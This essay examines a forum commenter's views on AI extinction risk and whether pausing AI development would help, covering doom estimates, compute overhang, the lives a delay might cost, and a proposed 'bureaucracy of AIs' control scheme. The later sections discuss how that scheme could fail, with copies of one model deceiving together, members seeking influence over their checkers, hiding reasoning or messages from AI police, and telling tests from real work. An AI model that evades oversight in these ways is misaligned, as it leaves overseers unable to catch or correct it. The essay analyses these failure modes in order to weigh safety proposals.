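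The commenter with the speedboat cited Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. According to the commenter, Christiano's estimate of the danger was modest for the period just after AGI and rose to 40% later. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. That isn't a probability, and Zoellner said in the thread that no individual's opinion deserves as much trust as a prediction market. Still, it removes one reason to think that concerned experts place nearly all of the danger in the distant future.

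### Whether technology makes the world less violent

Zoellner did offer one positive reason for optimism. Asked whether humans would still control the world after AGI, Zoellner answered that ordinary people do not control it now, and expected to be treated about as well by "our new AGI overlords" as by present rulers. A reader asked why, since rulers today need reasonably healthy societies and an AI might not. Zoellner replied that half the people on Earth would want to kill someone with Zoellner's political and religious beliefs, and that safety depends on a balance of incentives rather than on kindness. Zoellner said the one bit allowed for the chance that AGI could upset that balance, but added that in the past, better technology and economic growth had brought less war and genocide.

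Others disputed the history. One wrote that the world wars depended on automatic weapons, the Holocaust on railways and the Rwandan genocide on radio. Zoellner linked to charts showing a decline. The critic replied that the chart of wars showed the share of years with a war rather than the number of deaths, and that technological progress had driven colonialism and the genocides that came with it. Zoellner answered that the probability of dying by violence had also fallen.

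Another objection, harder to answer with charts, is that a few huge events account for so many violent deaths that one more could sharply raise the average. A technology could save 250,000 people a year from violent death but carry a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a war that kills a billion. On average, it would kill a million people a year, four times as many as it saved. Yet there is a 90% chance that a century would pass without the war, and historians would then see only the fall in violent deaths.

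Zoellner agreed that rare disasters matter, but asked why AGI should be worse than nuclear war, biological weapons or swarms of killer drones. The critic answered that "technology" is too broad a category, because it includes both speedboats and nuclear weapons, and that people should judge AGI separately. Zoellner again asked for evidence that AGI in particular is likely to be destructive.

The historical trend is evidence about how technology has affected violence among humans, but how far it applies to AGI depends on what caused it. If people became safer partly because states needed them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, the trend may not continue with a technology that can replace them in all three roles. The commenter whose long argument Zoellner had rejected made roughly this point. Zoellner objected that slavery and genocide had been normal for most of history, even though states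 consisted of humans then too. That is a good objection to the idea that dependence on people guarantees good treatment, but it gives no reason to expect better treatment once the dependence ends.

In the same exchange Zoellner called AGI "uniquely friendly" because it begins as mere software and affects the real world only if people let it. They could check its proposals before acting on them, or require a mathematical proof that an action would not kill everyone. The other commenter thought competition would make this difficult. If one country waits to verify every plan, a rival has a reason to develop attacks that work faster than people can check them. The commenter's own employer was already building language models into its product. Starting as software does let developers test a system before relying on it, but thousands of companies and governments would have to do this, and they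 do not all have the same reasons to be patient.

### What a low estimate means for a pause

Several readers who accepted 2–20% objected to calling it low. One thought it still made AI the most important issue in the world, and another wanted the planet to mobilize as if for total war, if that would help. Some people inside AI companies also consider similar numbers high. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that DeepMind research scientist Neel Nanda puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and considers that "ridiculously high". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* covers a similar estimate from September 2026. Zoellner did not say in the thread whether 2–20% was worrying. Zoellner placed most of the danger in the case where AGI comes soon,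 and less than 1% in the case where it comes after 2040.

A low estimate does reduce what a pause can achieve. If a pause removed a tenth of the danger, it would lower a 20% chance of doom by two percentage points, but a 2% chance by only a fifth of a point. The pause would still reduce the danger in both cases, so a lower estimate cannot by itself make a helpful pause harmful. A pause that increased the danger through an overhang would likewise be harmful at either estimate. The size of the estimate affects the verdict when the reduction in danger must be weighed against other harms, such as delayed medical treatments or lost income.

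Zoellner mentions no such drawbacks in the post or its thread, though other opponents of a pause often do. The closest Zoellner comes is remarking that AI could prevent mass extinctions as well as cause them, which was meant only to offset someone else's list of dangers. The remark might suggest that delay leaves humanity exposed to other dangers for longer, but Zoellner did not apply it to a pause.

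The estimate also fits awkwardly with the argument about a sudden jump. One reason Zoellner gives for ignoring *A List of Lethalities* is that it assumes a fast takeoff. Zoellner can consistently think that AI will improve gradually if left alone and abruptly after a pause, but then the 2–20% describes a world without a pause and may be too low for a world with one. To say how much too low, Zoellner would have to explain why a sudden jump is dangerous. In the overhang thread, Zoellner explains that developers would face models far more powerful than any they had studied. This is very close to the argument that powerful systems are unpredictable, to which Zoellner allows a single bit.

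Deference to experts may not favour Zoellner's side on policy either. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Slowing is milder than a pause, and researchers may be better judges of AI than of policy. But Zoellner recommends surveying experts as the right way to average over more arguments than one person can weigh, and the question of whether to slow down involves that many arguments.

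## Whether more time would make AI safer

Supporters of a pause usually hope researchers would use the time to learn how to control AI. Zoellner's fullest account of what such research needs is the 2022 post on alignment strategies, and many of its verdicts depend on how long takeoff lasts.

| Approach | Zoellner's verdict in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Proving mathematically that an AI is safe | Won't work |
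| Ordinary trial and error | More promising than Yudkowsky's colleagues think, but not great |
| Writing down the right goal for an AI to maximize | Not likely |
| Simulating a human brain | Next to impossible, because superintelligence is easier to build |
| Confining an AI to a box with a text terminal | No chance |
| Asking a superintelligent AI to solve alignment | A last resort |
| Developing enough theory to guide the engineering | Better than 50%, an estimate taken from the alignment researcher John Wentworth |
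| Building a "bureaucracy" of limited AIs | Much better than 50% if takeoff lasts even a few years |

Zoellner also considered drastic ways of buying time. Yudkowsky had suggested that a group close to building superintelligence, but with no solution to alignment, could stop everyone else from building it, for instance by making nanobots that melt the world's graphics chips. Zoellner thought such moves were almost certainly possible but advised against them, arguing that people who saw no hope of solving alignment would do better to ask an AI to solve it than to try to delay. This suggests that Zoellner saw little value in time without a promising way to use it, though the advice was for desperate people considering sabotage and doesn't settle whether a negotiated pause would be worthwhile.

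### Testing and proof

To prove an AI safe, a researcher would define a property mathematically, such as humans always being able to switch the system off, and then show that a certain design must have it. Zoellner objected that every proof rests on assumptions, and that one of them eventually turns out to be false. Zoellner's example was the one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random key of the same length. Nobody can break it if the key stays secret and is never reused, but people do reuse keys. Zoellner also expected proofs to make AI slow. Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, is millions of times slower than ordinary computing, and a developer who accepted such a slowdown would lose to one who didn't.

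One commenter argued the opposite, that a system with a proof is much safer than one without because it can fail only if an assumption fails. Zoellner replied that the fair comparison was with a system that had no proof but had survived years of expert testing, and preferred AES, a standard modern cipher, to the one-time pad. The commenter answered that AES is merely more convenient, because its keys are short.

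The commenter was right about the ciphers, but Zoellner's worry about assumptions still applies to AI. A proof that an AI is harmless would need assumptions about people and the world, which are far harder to check than whether someone has reused a key.

In later comments, Zoellner argued that an AI's design matters much more for safety than the goal its developers train it to pursue. Zoellner claimed that for any goal, one could build an agent that scores very well on it and destroys the world, but that some useful designs would never destroy the world. Steve Byrnes, an alignment researcher, considered the second claim trivial if "useful" meant only slightly useful. If it meant powerful enough to be AGI, Byrnes thought Zoellner was claiming to have solved AI safety, and wanted to see the details.

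In 2022, Zoellner cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as an example of a safe design, which could not change its own code, affect the outside world or make long-term plans. The example is much less reassuring now that developers sell models as agents that write software and carry out long tasks.

People who trust testing more than proof have a reason to want working systems to study. Researchers could not have learned from GPT-3 how a system that makes long-term plans goes wrong. Zoellner does not use this as an argument against a pause, but wrote that the two most promising approaches improve as people learn more about AI, and advised newcomers to practise on real problems with existing tools.

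Some of this practice does not need frontier models, so a pause in AI training would not interrupt it. For example, Zoellner recommended studying decentralized autonomous organizations, groups that run themselves through software on a blockchain, because their members are often anonymous and hackers constantly attack them.

Zoellner was much less confident that trial and error could handle superintelligence, because one mistake might be fatal. If the step from human-level AI to superintelligence took 100 years, Zoellner would be extremely confident that trial and error would work. But even sceptics of a fast takeoff expected a decade at most, which Zoellner thought was too short.

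Yudkowsky says something similar in *A List of Lethalities*, which Zoellner later chose to ignore. Yudkowsky claims that people are not on course to overcome the difficulties in time and on the first critical try, but he does not say that any of them would be impossible to overcome with 100 years and unlimited retries. In 2022, then, the two agreed that a long interval would help enormously but disagreed about whether anything could work without one.

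### A bureaucracy of AIs

Zoellner's favourite approach is modelled on how people use rules and divided powers to control large organizations such as Google or the US military. Some AIs would propose plans, others would compete to explain to humans how dangerous the plans were, and humans would decide.

In a follow-up post, *Bureaucracy of AIs*, Zoellner described the design in more detail. Each member would be an AI of roughly human ability that answers questions truthfully and accepts being switched off. Managers would divide a problem into parts, problem solvers would work on the parts, collators would combine the results, and inspectors would check everyone's work. Police AIs would look for encrypted or hidden messages, and humans would read a small share of the communication.

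Zoellner thought such a bureaucracy could solve problems that a large enough team of scientists would eventually solve, such as designing a fusion reactor. Alignment was probably not one of them, since the approach suits questions whose answers people can check. But Zoellner hoped that a bureaucracy could design slightly stronger members for the next one, and that repeating this would lead to a full solution. The minimum standard of safety was that the system should have less than a 50% chance of killing a billion people.

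The main safety argument is that the members of an AI bureaucracy would catch one another. If a single superintelligent AI had a 1% chance of betraying its users on each task, the chance of at least one betrayal in 300 tasks would be 95%. In a bureaucracy, the loyal members could report a traitor before it did much harm. This works only if the members fail independently. Copies of one model would probably share its flaws, and a situation that led one copy to deceive might lead the copies serving as inspectors and police to do the same.

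JustisMills, who helped edit the post, raised three objections. Building members that met all of Zoellner's requirements might be harder than organizing them. Members that wanted to perform well would have a reason to seek influence over those checking them. The share of messages that humans could read would probably be too small to matter.

Zoellner answered that the members would have fixed roles, with no promotions to seek or departments to expand, and would shut down when the task ended. Humans could also read more of the messages during training, when the AIs would not know whether the problem was real.

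JustisMills considered cost one of the main weaknesses. While one laboratory paid for dozens of copies and all the checking, another could use its single model immediately, and a third could build a stronger one. Zoellner fully accepted this and simply asked people not to deploy an unaligned superintelligence.

This objection makes a pause more attractive, although neither of them drew that conclusion. Zoellner wanted developers to keep each member at human level by limiting its size or computing power, which is in effect a voluntary cap on training. If every developer faced the same cap, a careful laboratory would be less likely to lose to a rival with a stronger model. The cap would not remove the extra cost of the copies, and Zoellner doubted that the world could keep such an agreement.

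### AGI after 2040

A comment under *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* is almost certainly Zoellner's, since it answers a question to the post's author. The writer expects AGI in 3 to 15 years and puts the probability of doom below 1% if it arrives after 2040. This assumes that people will learn to control AI if systems at the current "near-human-ish" level are around for another decade.

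If Zoellner was writing in 2024, the 15 years end in 2039, so the 10% of cases in which AGI comes late are roughly those in which it arrives after 2040. Those cases would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the total danger, so nearly all of the 2–20% must come from AGI arriving sooner. That makes a pause look attractive, because if ten more years with today's AI would nearly eliminate the danger, governments could try to provide those years by stopping development of anything stronger.

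Zoellner could answer that a pause would create an overhang, leading to the 32,000-fold jump estimated in the thread under *Against "argument from overhang risk"*. If this happened, by 2040 people would have had plenty of time with near-human AI but none with the systems the jump skipped.

This is a good reason to worry about how a pause ends, but it does not explain why researchers would fail to learn to control AI during the pause, since they would still have the near-human systems that the comment says they need. For the same reason, Zoellner cannot easily use Belrose's argument in *AI pause will likely backfire* that alignment research suffers if researchers can test their ideas only on current models. If governments lifted a pause in small steps, researchers might get both the decade and the intermediate systems.

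Another answer is that it matters why AGI arrives late. If thousands of well-funded researchers try to build it until 2040 and fail, their failure is evidence that each improvement takes a lot of work, and later improvements will probably come slowly too. A pause would delay AGI without making it any harder to build, so that delay would not be evidence that later improvements will be slow.

This is the better answer, but it is incomplete. Zoellner's stated reason for optimism about a late AGI is that people would have time to learn, and a pause would provide time. The figure of under 1% may rest on both the learning and the evidence that AGI is hard. Zoellner does not say in the comment how much each contributes, so it is unclear how much a pause would reduce the danger by Zoellner's own estimate.

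### What a seven-year delay might cost

If AGI could prevent deaths from disease and old age, even a pause that made AI safer would allow some of those deaths to happen. As an illustration that is not Zoellner's, suppose that AGI would arrive in 2033 with a 10% chance of killing everyone, that a pause would delay it to 2040, and that a safe AGI would end ordinary deaths at once. About 60 million people die each year, so 420 million would die during the delay, or about 5% of the 8 billion people now alive. If the pause cut the risk from 10% to 1%, it would save 720 million lives on average, for a net saving of 300 million.

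| Risk after a seven-year pause | Lives saved by lower risk | Lives lost to delay | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 720 million | 420 million | 300 million saved |
| 4.75% | 420 million | 420 million | None |
| 6% | 320 million | 420 million | 100 million lost |
| 10% (no change) | 0 | 420 million | 420 million lost |

A seven-year pause has to reduce the risk by a little over five percentage points to break even. If the original risk is 2%, the bottom of Zoellner's range, even a pause that eliminates it falls short. The earlier point that a low estimate cannot by itself turn a helpful pause into a harmful one therefore doesn't hold when the delay itself does a lot of harm.

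Another LessWrong member made a similar calculation in *Guys I might be an e/acc*, whose title refers to accelerationism. The member assumed that AGI was 40 years away and that a ten-year pause would cut the risk from 10% to 5%. Under those assumptions, a pause would allow 600 million ordinary deaths and prevent 400 million expected deaths from AI. Commenters pointed out that small changes to these rough guesses would reverse the result. The member agreed and ended up only "extremely weakly" against a pause.

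Both calculations depend heavily on the assumption that AGI would quickly end ordinary death. If cures took decades, or never came, a delay would lead to far fewer deaths. Both calculations also leave out people who are not yet born, though Zoellner cares about humanity's distant descendants too. One commenter noted that if a trillion people would live after AGI, reducing the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save a billion of them on average.

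### What changed between 2022 and 2024

Zoellner became more dismissive of a fast takeoff. In 2022 Zoellner considered it a real possibility, gave separate advice for it and conceded that Yudkowsky had probably been the better forecaster in such a world. *Bureaucracy of AIs* also says that its approach is probably irrelevant if takeoff is rapid. In the later post on doom, Zoellner said that a fast takeoff was one of the assumptions that conflicted with reality. Zoellner added in the comments that there may be limits to how far ahead any intelligence can predict, and that science can go no faster than its physical experiments.

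Some of Zoellner's reasoning appears in an exchange that seems to date from 2022. Zoellner agreed that programming assistants such as Copilot speed up AI development, but saw their arrival as a sign that takeoff would be slow or moderate, because humans are slower than machines and, by Amdahl's law, the slow part of a process limits the whole. If people do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the whole can go at most ten times faster, however fast the machines become. Michaël Trazzi, another commenter, replied that this depends on whether AI can replace human labour, and that Copilot looked like the start of that.

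Zoellner's view of language models may have shifted too. In the discussion of whether AI would run out of training data, Zoellner expected a sufficiently large language model to solve every problem from the Putnam, a very difficult university mathematics competition. In 2024 or later, Zoellner described transformers as fundamentally incapable of reasoning about anything outside their training data. These statements are compatible if Putnam problems resemble material that a model has already seen, but Zoellner expected much less from scale in the later one. The later comments don't suggest a change of mind about the supply of data.

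Zoellner supported the later view with a calculation. Stockfish, a chess program, checks millions of positions per move. A transformer doing the same would have to hold them all in its context at once, and because training cost grows with the square of the context length, nobody could afford it this century. But good human players examine only a tiny fraction of those positions, and a transformer that learned which moves were worth considering would not need to copy Stockfish.

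In the 2022 post, Zoellner considered whether the world could freeze AI at all, and in the overhang comments, what would follow if it did. *Bureaucracy of AIs* discusses what a developer with human-level AI and a six-month lead might do. One option Zoellner listed, without recommending it, was to demonstrate the dangers in the hope of frightening governments into restricting AGI. Because these three texts address different questions, they are not evidence of whether Zoellner's view of a pause changed.

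### What Zoellner's predictions depend on

When Donald Hobson doubted that the next neural networks would make advances in physics, Zoellner asked whether an AI with a perfect Putnam score would also be superhuman at the Yang–Mills mass gap. The mass gap is half of a problem with a million-dollar prize. Solving the full problem requires proving that Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined and that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

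Hobson answered that the Putnam archive holds only 240 questions, far too few to train a neural network on. Hobson thought AI might still become very good at proofs that a computer can check, because it could practise them without human examples, but that it would need a physicist to turn a vague question into a formal one and to assemble the results.

Zoellner was the more optimistic of the two, but still thought some problems were probably beyond a group of human-level AIs. *Bureaucracy of AIs* lists the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as one of them.

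The argument from human slowness depends on how much of the work people still do. If their share falls from a tenth to a hundredth, the maximum speed-up under Amdahl's law rises from 10 times to 100. Computing power and the time experiments take may then become the main limits, and Zoellner's later point about physical experiments would matter more than his earlier one about people.

The hope that another decade would let people control AI depends on AI staying near its current level, as Zoellner's comment assumed. If developers keep building stronger models, control methods developed on one generation may not work on the next.

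A bureaucracy of AIs would face the same difficulty. Its police and human overseers depend on reading messages, and Zoellner also counted on the members not being able to tell a test from real work. Stronger members might learn to hide their reasoning or recognize a test.

A cap on the largest training runs might keep AI capabilities near one level for longer and give people time to catch up, although better algorithms could still produce stronger models without exceeding the cap.
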